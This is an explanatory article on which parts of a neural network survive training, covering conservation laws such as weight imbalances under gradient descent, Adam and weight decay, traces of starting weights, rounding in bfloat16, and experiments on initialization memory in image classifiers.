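# Structure that survives training in neural networks, and how to detect it

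## What could stay fixed when a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Before training, the weights are set to random values, called the starting weights. Training changes them a little at a time until the function gives useful outputs. But some things can survive these changes, including a quantity that the update rule doesn't change, a trace of the starting weights, or an ability learned early that later training hides without removing. This matters to a developer who trains a model to stop giving dangerous instructions and wants to know whether the ability is gone or merely unused.

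### How training changes the weights

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of deep learning theory, defines a training run by its architecture, dataset, task, and learning rule with its random start. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's arithmetic, typically a series of layers that each multiply their input by a table of weights and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input are its activations. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights change only during training.

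A loss expresses the task as a single number, which is higher when the network's outputs on the data are worse. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving each weight w a small distance in the direction that reduces it. The update is new w = w − ηg, where the gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and η is the learning rate.

A network with one weight, w, might output w times its input x. If x is 2, the desired output is 6 and the weight starts at 1, then the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step changes the weight to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. After more steps the weight approaches 3. If every training example had x = 0 instead, the output would be 0 whatever the weight was, so the gradient would be zero. The weight would then stay at 1, but only because the data carry no information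 about it.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. Plain SGD uses the same learning rate η for every weight, so a weight whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less. Adam, the other common method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is about 1 whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10, and the weight moves by about η per step. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore barely moves under SGD but moves as much as any other steadily pushed weight under Adam, so what stays fixed depends on the optimizer as well as on the data.

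Most training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. One way to do this is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. But Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) instead subtracts the decay term ηλw separately, where η is the learning rate, λ is the decay strength and w is the weight. This method, AdamW, has become the default in many software frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which gives 0.01 as a common value of λ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models. With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay multiplies a weight by 0.9999 per step, so a weight with no gradient would fall to about 37% of its size in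 10,000 steps.

### The stages of a language model's training

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stages of training in their usual order. In the first stage, pretraining, developers start from random weights and train the model to predict a very large body of text. This produces the base model, which is fluent but not yet fit for specific uses. All training after that is called post-training.

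Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a much smaller set of example answers. The kind of loss stays the same and only the data change (*Controllable AI*, 2026). Reinforcement learning then replaces the fixed answers with outputs the model writes itself. A scoring procedure rates these outputs, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The score may come from a second network that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

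Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A finished chatbot therefore has several earlier states, and it may closely resemble one and barely resemble another.

### Directions, subspaces and linear probes

Much of the evidence concerns directions. If a layer has only two activations, each input gives a point on a plane, and a direction is an arrow of length 1 on that plane, such as (0.6, 0.8). We measure a point along a direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For an input at (3, 1), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If training moves the point to (−1, 4), it has moved five units, but its measurement is −0.6 + 3.2, which is still 2.6, because the movement was at right angles to the arrow. Comparing the raw points would therefore show a large change, even though nothing changed along this direction.

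A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a chosen set of directions. One direction on a floor gives a line, and any two that are not parallel give the whole floor. North and east give the same floor as northeast and northwest, so two networks can use the same subspace without sharing any of the directions they combine to form it. Researchers usually compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cutoff for a match is partly a choice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of a tool that splits activations into many candidate feature directions, counts two of these directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

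A linear probe tests whether a property of the input can be read from a layer's activations along one direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, such as sentences in the past and present tense, and fits a simple classifier that measures each activation along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. If past-tense sentences mostly fall above the threshold and present-tense ones below it, the layer carries information about tense that a linear classifier can detect. Researchers often fit one probe per layer. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to models that look for security flaws in code, mentions the number of lines in a program as a simple property a probe might predict. A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information.

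### Four things "fixed structure" can mean

The strictest kind of fixed structure is a conserved quantity, a function of the weights whose value the training rule leaves unchanged. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with two weights, a and b, and output abx. Under idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 1 and continues until ab = 6, the weights end near 2.77 and 2.16, but a² − b² is still 3. A conserved quantity remains conserved when the dataset changes, but generally not when the update rule does. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) works out how weight decay, random batches and finite step sizes break these conservation laws.

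Inherited structure can be traced to the starting weights or to an earlier training stage. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. The relative size of the starting weights in the two layers persists through pretraining and influences what the network learns during fine-tuning. It persists because it is a conserved quantity in these networks, so it is both inherited and conserved. To identify inheritance, an experimenter changes the starting point and holds the data, architecture and update rule constant. If the structure changes too, it was inherited.

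Another kind is common structure, which separate training runs reach because of the architecture or the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of token, and finds the same large-scale layout in four models with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices). Retraining from a new seed can test for common structure. For example, a half-trained network and the finished one might both separate French text from English. The separation may have persisted from the halfway point, or training on the data may have kept reinforcing it. If runs from other seeds also develop the separation, it did not depend on the first run's particular starting weights.

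Networks can represent the same structure along different directions, though. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine small language models trained from different seeds and found that their internal coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. A dictionary of features fitted to one model failed on another until a single matrix multiplication aligned the two. So when two networks share the exact same direction without being aligned first, shared training data alone is a poor explanation.

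Calling structure hard to change is a prediction that further training could alter it, but only slowly or with a lot of resources. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied 99 tokens that Google reserved in its Gemma 3 models and left unused. Each token has its own row of weights, called its embedding. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles whose symbols were either these tokens or ordinary ones such as letters and adjectives. Accuracy reached about 90% in under 500 steps with ordinary symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. Showing that something is hard to change requires this kind of measurement, with training aimed at the change and a control that shows the normal speed.

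It is less certain why the unused embeddings were slow to retrain. They had drifted together during training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 against 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and Lazić and colleagues suspect that this makes them hard to tell apart. But letters also had an advantage because they had long been used as variable names. Either way, the unused embeddings had moved during training and were still slow to retrain.

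### Why "unchanged" does not mean "unchangeable"

Conversely, a weight can stay exactly at its starting value even though it would be easy to change. The one-weight network with x = 0 was an invented example, but language models contain real ones. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever in its training text. Gemma 3 uses the same table of weights for reading tokens and for predicting them, so every token's weights receive a gradient from prediction at every step. Many other models use two tables, and in those models the input embedding of a token that never appears in training receives no gradient. Weight decay shrinks the embedding toward zero if it is applied to that table; otherwise the embedding keeps its random starting value. It survives only because the token was absent from the training data. A prompt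 that contains the token may still produce garbled output.

Weights can also stay fixed simply because of rounding. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. This format rounds away any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. An update of 0.00001 leaves a weight of 0.01 unchanged, so repeated updates of that size don't add up. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this effect in models that control robots. At a typical learning rate, rounding erased 79 to 99% of the updates at the steps Singh checked. When the program kept the weights in a 32-bit format, at most 0.2% of them stayed unchanged in a step.

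In 40 public fine-tunes of one robot model, Singh found that a median of 22% of the sampled weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of the original model. Most of these matches are due to rounding, so they aren't good evidence that fine-tuning leaves a protected core intact.

Even when a training program keeps a precise copy of the weights, they can appear fixed while they are still being updated. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how small updates build up in the 32-bit copy for many steps before the 16-bit version of a weight changes to its next value. Two 16-bit snapshots from neighboring steps will therefore look nearly identical during normal training. To conclude that a weight resists change, a researcher needs to know that a gradient reached it and that the number format could record the update.

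### Three questions for any detection test

The claim that a model kept its structure is incomplete without a reference point, which could be the starting weights, a checkpoint partway through pretraining, the base model, or the model after supervised fine-tuning. The claim also has to specify whether the comparison is of weights, activations or outputs, since each can give a different answer.

A similarity score means little without a null comparison, which measures how much similarity would appear if nothing had been preserved. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this for activations. It records two networks' activations on the same inputs, shuffles the order of the inputs for one network, and computes the score again. The shuffle destroys any real correspondence, so many repetitions show what scores chance alone produces. For several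 popular scores, the chance level is well above zero and grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, because the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Shuffling is a weak test because it rules out only the absence of any relationship. If two networks process the same photographs, the photographs alone will give them something in common. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) therefore also scored random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks against 162 trained ones, and found that untrained networks can share structure with each other, though not the kind that training produces. A claim that a network inherited structure from its starting weights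 needs a stricter null, which is a network with the same architecture, data and training procedure but different starting weights.

*Does the surviving structure affect behavior or later learning?* A network can remain very similar to its earlier state and still behave differently. Simon and colleagues describe "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move but many tiny changes add up to a very different output. They reproduce an experiment with a 200-neuron network whose output is multiplied by a constant. When the constant was 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions needed for the task. When it was 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell.

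Conversely, a remnant may have no effect on present behavior but still affect what the network can learn later (its plasticity). In Anguita and colleagues' networks, for example, the relative size of the layers does not affect which solution pretraining favors, so testing the pretrained network's outputs would not reveal it. But it does change the internal features that produce those outputs, and therefore the solution that fine-tuning reaches.

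## What the mathematics of gradient descent leaves unchanged

In Anguita and colleagues' networks, the relative size of the two layers survived pretraining because each update changes both layers in a coordinated way. The same effect occurs in linear regression, where the model is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two weights that always move together

Suppose a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has input (1, 1) and desired output 1, and its weights start at (2, −3). The first output is −1, which is 2 too low. Since both inputs are 1, the two weights have the same gradient, and each step adds the same amount to both. Training stops when w₁ + w₂ = 1, which happens at (3, −2). The difference w₁ − w₂ remains 5 throughout training.

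The difference w₁ − w₂ has no effect on the model's output for the training example. But on the input (1, −1), the model outputs w₁ − w₂, which is 5. A model whose weights start at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0 on the same input. Both models fit the training data perfectly, and their outputs on the new input differ only because their starting weights did.

Larger linear models behave the same way, because the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, there are at least 900 independent directions along which the weights never move. This remains true with large steps, random batches and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), because every update is still a combination of the training inputs. Weight decay, however, shrinks all the weights, including the part that the gradients leave unchanged.

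Adam can preserve a different quantity. If the input were (1, 2), the second weight's gradient would always be twice the first's, and gradient descent would leave 2w₁ − w₂ unchanged. Adam's steps hardly depend on a gradient's size, so it would move both weights by almost the same amount and leave w₁ − w₂ almost unchanged.

This depends on a gap in the data. If we add a second example with input (1, −1) and desired output 0, training reduces the difference from 5 to 0. Some quantities stay fixed whatever the data are, but only in models that multiply weights together.

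### A quantity that no dataset can change

The simplest such model is Tran and colleagues' toy network, which has weights a and b and outputs abx for input x. The weights affect the output only through their product ab, so (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (a, b) = (1, 1) give the same function. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes as ab increases. Raising a by a small amount changes ab by b times that amount, so the gradient for a is gb. Likewise, the gradient for b is ga.

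In gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weight a changes at the rate −gb, so a² changes at the rate 2a × (−gb) = −2gab. The weight b changes at the rate −ga, so b² changes at the rate 2b × (−ga), which is also −2gab. The difference a² − b², called the imbalance, therefore never changes. The data and the loss affect these rates only through g, which cancels in the difference.

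Suppose ab = 2 fits the data. A network that starts at (2, 0.5) has an imbalance of 3.75, so it ends at about (2.149, 0.931), the only positive weights with that imbalance and a product of 2. A network that starts at (1, 1) has no imbalance and ends at about (1.414, 1.414). Both networks compute x before training and 2x afterwards, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs at either point.

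The two networks differ in how fast they learn next. Under gradient flow, the product ab changes at the rate −g(a² + b²). At the end of training, a² + b² is 5.48 in the first network and 4 in the second. If the target then changed from 2 to 3, the first network's output would start moving 37% faster than the second's. Since a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4(ab)²), this speed depends only on the imbalance a² − b² among networks that compute the same function.

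### What finite steps do

Real training takes finite steps. A step of size η replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga. When we square and subtract these, the terms containing η cancel as before, but the terms containing η² do not:

new imbalance = (1 − η²g²) × old imbalance.

With the loss ½(ab − 2)², g is ab − 2, which is −1 at the starting point (2, 0.5). If η is 0.1, the first step lowers the imbalance by 1%, from 3.75 to 3.7125. Later steps lower it less because g shrinks as the fit improves, and the whole run lowers it by about 1.4%. If η is 0.01, the first step lowers it by only 0.01%, but the run needs about ten times as many steps, so the total reduction is about 0.11%.

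Larger steps have a much bigger effect. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the original distance and the weights can't settle. Training near this limit is called training at the edge of stability. In the two-weight model, the curvature at a solution is a² + b², so the endpoint (2.149, 0.931) is stable only if η is below about 0.365.

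If we start at (2, 0.5) with η at 0.4, the product overshoots to 2.86, falls back to 0.95, and then oscillates around 2 with shrinking errors. Each swing makes g large again, which reduces the imbalance. The weights settle near (1.80, 1.11), where the imbalance is 1.99.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, derived how far the imbalance must shrink. A solution with product y can be stable only if its imbalance is at most 2√(1/η² − y²), which is 3 in this example. The imbalance stops shrinking when the oscillation stops, so it usually settles at a nonzero value. In their simulations with a target of 1, it stopped right at the limit. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) also finds that leftover oscillations in a two-factor model move the weights toward flatter, more balanced solutions.

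Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis also studied a linear network with two hidden units, which has three conserved quantities under gradient flow. All three changed at the edge of stability, even though the weights oscillated along only one direction at a time.

### Random batches, momentum, weight decay and Adam

With SGD, each batch of examples gives its own value of g. The imbalance shrinks by a factor that depends on g², so the effects of positive and negative errors don't cancel. If the training labels are noisy, g keeps changing sign after the model has found the best average fit, and the imbalance keeps shrinking while the output barely changes. With η at 0.01 and g typically around 1, about 37% of the imbalance would remain after 10,000 steps. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a general rule for this drift, that the quantity moves in whichever direction reduces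 the gradient noise.

Momentum changes which quantities are conserved. At (2, 0.5), b starts out moving four times as fast as a, and with momentum that difference in speed is enough to change the imbalance, even in the limit of infinitely small steps. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) counted the conserved quantities that remain in two-layer networks with r hidden units. If the network is linear and r is small enough, the number of independent conserved quantities falls from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r − 1)/2, or from 55 to 45 with ten hidden units. If the hidden units use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the number falls from r to zero. The remaining quantities in linear networks depend on the weights' speeds as well as their values, so a researcher couldn't compute them from saved weights alone.

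Weight decay shrinks both weights by the same factor, and the imbalance by the square of that factor. If weight decay alone would reduce a weight to 37% of its value after 10,000 steps, it reduces the imbalance to about 14% in the same time. The loss can't restore the imbalance, because it depends only on ab. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes weight decay as the only restoring force along directions that leave a model's predictions unchanged, so its strength determines how long the old values last.

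Yet under gradient flow this decay is completely predictable. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proved that each conservation law for training without weight decay has a counterpart for training with it. Scaling the final weights back up by the total factor by which decay shrank them returns the original conserved quantity to its starting value. In practice, the remaining imbalance eventually becomes too small to matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) found that a standard recipe with momentum and weight decay left no accuracy gap between image classifiers started at very different weight scales.

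Adam conserves a different quantity, at least in the smallest case. An idealized version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient. If a and b are both positive, their gradients gb and ga have the same sign, so both weights move by η in the same direction and a − b stays constant for as long as neither weight changes sign. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0.5), the difference stays at 1.5 and the weights end near (2.351, 0.851). The imbalance a² − b² rises from 3.75 to 4.80, whereas gradient descent with finite steps reduces it.

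Each row below starts at (2, 0.5) and trains until ab = 2.

| Update rule | Final weights | a² − b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.149, 0.931) | 3.75 | 5.48 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (2.138, 0.935) | 3.70 | 5.45 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.4 | (1.80, 1.11) | 1.99 | 4.47 |
| Idealized Adam, tiny steps | (2.351, 0.851) | 4.80 | 6.25 |

Adam's law doesn't seem to extend to larger networks. In the 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues generated random weights for two-layer linear networks, computed many possible gradients, and kept only their signs. In every network with more than two weights, the resulting update directions spanned the whole weight space, which rules out a conserved quantity. They found the same for attention layers. This is a numerical result for a simplified version of Adam without running averages, but it suggests that the laws of gradient flow are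 a poor guide to language models, which developers usually train with AdamW.

### The general definition

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) sets out the general theory. A conservation law for a model is a function of its weights that keeps its starting value under gradient flow, for every starting point and every dataset. By this definition, a² − b² is a conservation law, but w₁ − w₂ in the regression example is not, because a second training example could change it.

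A walker who always moves at right angles to the uphill direction stays at the same altitude. In the same way, h stays constant if training always moves the weights at right angles to the gradient of h. For the usual losses, this gives a condition that one can check without knowing the data:

∇h(θ) · ∇fᵢ(x; θ) = 0 for all weights θ, inputs x and outputs i.

Here ∇h lists how fast h changes with each weight, and ∇fᵢ does the same for the model's i-th output. For the model abx, ∇f is (bx, ax) and ∇h is (2a, −2b). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2abx − 2abx = 0.

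The condition also gives the number of independent laws, which is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in which the weights can move. These directions include those in which some dataset could push the weights, and any new ones produced by alternating between such movements, just as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space by rolling and steering. The model abx has two weights and one direction of movement, so it has one independent law.

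Marcotte and colleagues used this count to show that researchers had already found all the conservation laws of two-layer linear and ReLU networks. Doubling a positive input to ReLU doubles its output, so doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Each hidden unit therefore behaves like the pair a and b. The sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant.

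### Laws for the parts of current models

Current language models rarely use ReLU. They consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Tran and colleagues derived the complete set of conservation laws for several versions of these layers and blocks.

*Feedforward blocks.* GELU and SiLU are smooth curves that resemble ReLU, but doubling their input doesn't exactly double their output, so doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones changes the function the block computes. Tran and colleagues proved that feedforward blocks with GELU or SiLU have no conservation laws, apart from constants that don't depend on the weights.

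Many recent models use SwiGLU blocks, which have conservation laws. A SwiGLU block computes A(SiLU(Bx) × Cx), where A, B and C are tables of weights and × multiplies matching entries. Each hidden unit has one row in B, one row in C and one column in A. Multiplying the row in C by a nonzero number and dividing the column in A by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. As a result, the squared length of the column minus the squared length of the row is conserved. None of these laws involve B. A block with 192 inputs and 768 hidden units has 442,368 weights and 768 laws, one per hidden unit.

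*Attention.* An attention layer has several heads. Each head uses two tables of numbers, Q and K, to set how much each token draws on the others, and two more, V and O, to carry the information across. Q and K affect the output only through their product, as do V and O. The conserved quantities for each head are the tables QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO. Their diagonal entries are imbalances like a² − b², and the other entries compare pairs of columns. If a head has 64 dimensions, each of these conserved tables has 2,080 independent entries. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single head has no other conservation laws, and Tran and colleagues extended the proof to several heads.

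Many models use rotary encoding, which represents word order by rotating pairs of coordinates in each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Most ways of trading scale between Q and K then change the output, because they don't commute with these rotations. Only one conservation law per coordinate pair survives, so a 64-dimensional head has 32 laws for Q and K instead of 2,080. The laws for V and O stay the same.

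Mixture-of-experts models contain many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes. The gate has one row of weights per expert. It computes a score from each row and uses softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. Adding the same numbers to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the shares unchanged. The sum of the rows is therefore conserved, and each expert keeps its own SwiGLU laws. This remains true when the gate uses only the few highest-scoring experts for each token, as long as it uses at least two.

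Tran and colleagues state the same gating law for a variant that replaces softmax with normalized sigmoid scores, but this appears to be a mistake. With two experts, the gradients for the two rows add up to zero under softmax, but under normalized sigmoid gating they generally don't unless the scores are equal or the experts give the same output.

### Testing the laws in real networks

The 2025 paper by Marcotte and colleagues also gives an error bound for SGD without momentum or weight decay. A step changes h by an amount proportional to η, plus a remainder proportional to η². The first part is zero because the step is at right angles to the gradient of h. Adding up the remainders gives

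expected change in h ≤ ½ × C × G × (sum of the squared step sizes),

where C limits how sharply h curves and G limits the average squared length of the gradient. With a constant step size η, the bound after k steps is proportional to η²k. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/k, the bound stays finite however long training lasts. The weak point is G, since nobody can guarantee in general that a deep network's gradients will stay below a fixed limit.

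To test the bound, Marcotte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They tracked one conserved quantity in the first block at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, with ten random seeds for each. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to classify film reviews, and tracked the query and key weights of one head. In both networks the error grew with the square of the learning rate, as predicted. But the runs lasted only 50 steps, so they provide little evidence about full training.

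Tran and colleagues ran longer tests on image models and small language models. As a control, they also tracked similar quantities that should not be conserved, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK in place of QᵀQ − KᵀK, since a difference like QᵀQ − KᵀK could stay constant simply because the weights hardly moved. The conserved quantities stayed close to their starting values, and the others drifted further.

Even so, the main tests on language models were undemanding. The models had 12 layers, each only 192 numbers wide. On WikiText-103, the larger of the two text datasets, they trained for 15,000 steps with learning rates of at most 0.00001. The squared learning rates in those runs add up to at most 0.0000015, so the bound implies almost no change unless the gradients are very large.

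Tran and colleagues' gating experiments probably didn't test the law that their paper proves. The conserved quantity in that law is a sum with no squared terms, so C is zero and SGD should preserve it exactly, apart from rounding. Yet they report an error that grows during training. Their theorem concerns the sum across experts, but their appendix describes the tracked quantity as a sum over the entries of each expert's row.

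In *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, Medeiros (2026) measured the drift in small ReLU networks over a much wider range of learning rates. The conserved quantity was the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighboring layers. Each step changes it by exactly η² times the difference between the layers' squared gradients. The total drift was proportional to η raised to a power between about 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the network and the loss, rather than to η² as the per-step change might suggest.

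The two-weight model helps explain this. When η fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the total reduction in imbalance fell by a factor of about 13, which corresponds to scaling as η^1.1. Each smaller step reduces the imbalance less, but training needs more steps to reach the solution. The power approaches 2 only if the number of steps is fixed and training stops long before it converges.

A broken law can still be useful if we know how it breaks. *Neural Mechanics* tested its equations for broken laws, including their form under momentum, in large image networks. In VGG-16 with batch normalization, the equations describe how 12,751 separate combinations of weights change during training. A combination may end far from its starting value, but we can still calculate its path from that value and the training settings.

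### How far the theorems reach

Tran and colleagues' proofs cover single blocks, while a language model stacks dozens of them. At least some of the known laws still hold in a stack. As long as Q and K affect the loss only through their product, the calculation for a and b still applies, whatever the other layers do. Proving that a full model has no further laws is much harder.

In 2025, Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in a deep network without normalization layers, the conservation laws involving only one block's weights are the same as for that block alone. For image networks, they also ruled out laws that involve only the last weights of one block and the first weights of the next. A numerical search in networks with two blocks found no additional laws, except when the input was a single number.

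Both groups leave out layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size and appears throughout current language models. Normalization can create its own conservation laws. If multiplying all of a layer's incoming weights by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, the loss doesn't change either, so its gradient is at right angles to those weights. Gradient flow then keeps the sum of their squares constant. Finite steps increase this sum, because a step at right angles to the current weights ends farther from zero. A list of laws for blocks without normalization may therefore miss some that hold in real models.

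Requiring a conservation law to hold for every dataset also excludes many quantities that can survive a particular training run, such as the unchanged difference in the regression example and the embedding of a token that never appears in the training text. But under gradient flow, this requirement guarantees that a conserved quantity stays unchanged through both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Why a conserved number need not fix any behavior

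In the model abx, an imbalance of 3.75 is compatible with every function the model can compute, because for any number p there are weights with a² − b² = 3.75 and ab = p. Training could turn 2x into −7x without changing the imbalance. Marcotte and colleagues (2023) call conservation laws a "weak" form of implicit bias, meaning a tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In this model, the law selects among weights that compute the same function, and it affects the function itself only in how quickly it changes.

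A conserved quantity can matter very little. One example is the sum of the rows of weights in a language model's last layer, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The layer uses these rows to compute a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the gradient for each score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token was correct. These gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary, so the updates to the rows do too, and gradient descent leaves the sum of the rows unchanged.

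The average row therefore keeps its random starting value. This holds exactly for gradient descent and SGD, even with large steps or with momentum that starts from zero, if the model uses a separate table for reading tokens and there is no weight decay. Adding the same numbers to every row changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients that reach the earlier layers, because the added terms cancel. The average row would therefore be a perfect record of part of the starting weights, without affecting what the model outputs or learns next.

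## Experiments that vary only the starting weights

Researchers test whether the starting weights affect what a trained network can do by training the same network several times from different starting weights, with everything else kept the same. They can change the scale of the random weights, or keep the scale and draw new ones.

### Starting from larger or smaller weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* varies the scale of the starting weights. The researchers trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. They did this for every combination of five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks.

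They then calculated a quantity they call initialization memory. For each optimizer and batch size, they averaged the accuracy on new images over the ten seeds at each starting scale, and took

memory = highest average accuracy − lowest average accuracy.

If the best starting scale gives an average accuracy of 85% and the worst gives 60%, the memory is 25 percentage points. A memory of zero means the starting scale no longer affects average accuracy.

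With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, the memory was 26.5 points. Networks that started with the smallest weights classified 85.0% of new images correctly, compared with 58.6% for networks that started with the largest. Both groups got at least 99.5% of their training images right, so nobody could have predicted the gap from training accuracy.

At the same learning rate and batch size, the memory was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions. Adam ran without weight decay, so decay can't explain its low score.

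To check whether SGD only needed more time, the researchers trained for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 300. The memory stayed at about 26 points with batches of 128 and fell from 22.8 to 21.9 with batches of 16. This control used a single seed and five of the scales, but the standard deviation between seeds in the main SGD runs at those scales was at most about one point, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large change.

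Other changes to the training procedure worked better. With batches of 16, raising SGD's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the memory from 22.8 points to 9.7. Adding a penalty on large weights lowered it to 0.3. The standard recipe combined momentum and weight decay with a learning rate of 0.1 and randomly shifted and mirrored training images. With batches of 128, it reached 94.2% accuracy, the best in the study, from both the smallest and the largest starting weights. The researchers didn't run it at the 23 scales in between.

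Batch normalization may account for much of the SGD result. It rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling the layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The doubling also halves the gradient, because each weight must now move twice as far to have the same effect. SGD then takes a step half as long on weights twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Starting weights 25 times as large make the first relative changes 625 times smaller with SGD, but only 25 times smaller with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the gradient's size.

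The training times are consistent with this. With batches of 128, SGD needed at least seven times as many epochs to fit the training images with the largest starting weights as with the smallest, while Adam needed about the same number with both. The SGD networks with large starting weights may have fitted their images in the "lazy" way that Simon and colleagues describe, with features that stayed nearly random. If so, the starting scale mattered mainly because it set the effective speed of learning.

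### Three clocks of forgetting

Since 5,000 epochs of one procedure preserved a dependence that 300 epochs of another removed, the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten. The paper proposes three "clocks" instead. Each adds up, over all the training steps, the strength of one process that can erase the start. For K steps with a constant learning rate η, batch size B and weight decay λ, they are:

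- Kη²/B for SGD without weight decay,
- Kηλ for weight decay,
- Kη for adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

The SGD clock comes from the two-weight model, where each finite step changes the imbalance a² − b² in proportion to η². The part of this change caused by the random choice of examples shrinks as the batch grows.

With 40,000 training images and batches of 128, 300 epochs take about 94,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD clock reaches only 94,000 × 0.000001 / 128, or about 0.0007. Training for 5,000 epochs raises it to only 0.012. The table applies the same formula to other runs without weight decay. Like the paper's own estimates, it ignores the gradual fall in learning rate during the 300-epoch runs.

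| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The memory stays above 20 points while the clock is below 1, and is under 10 points once the clock passes 4. The clock doesn't order the results perfectly, but it predicts them much better than the number of epochs does.

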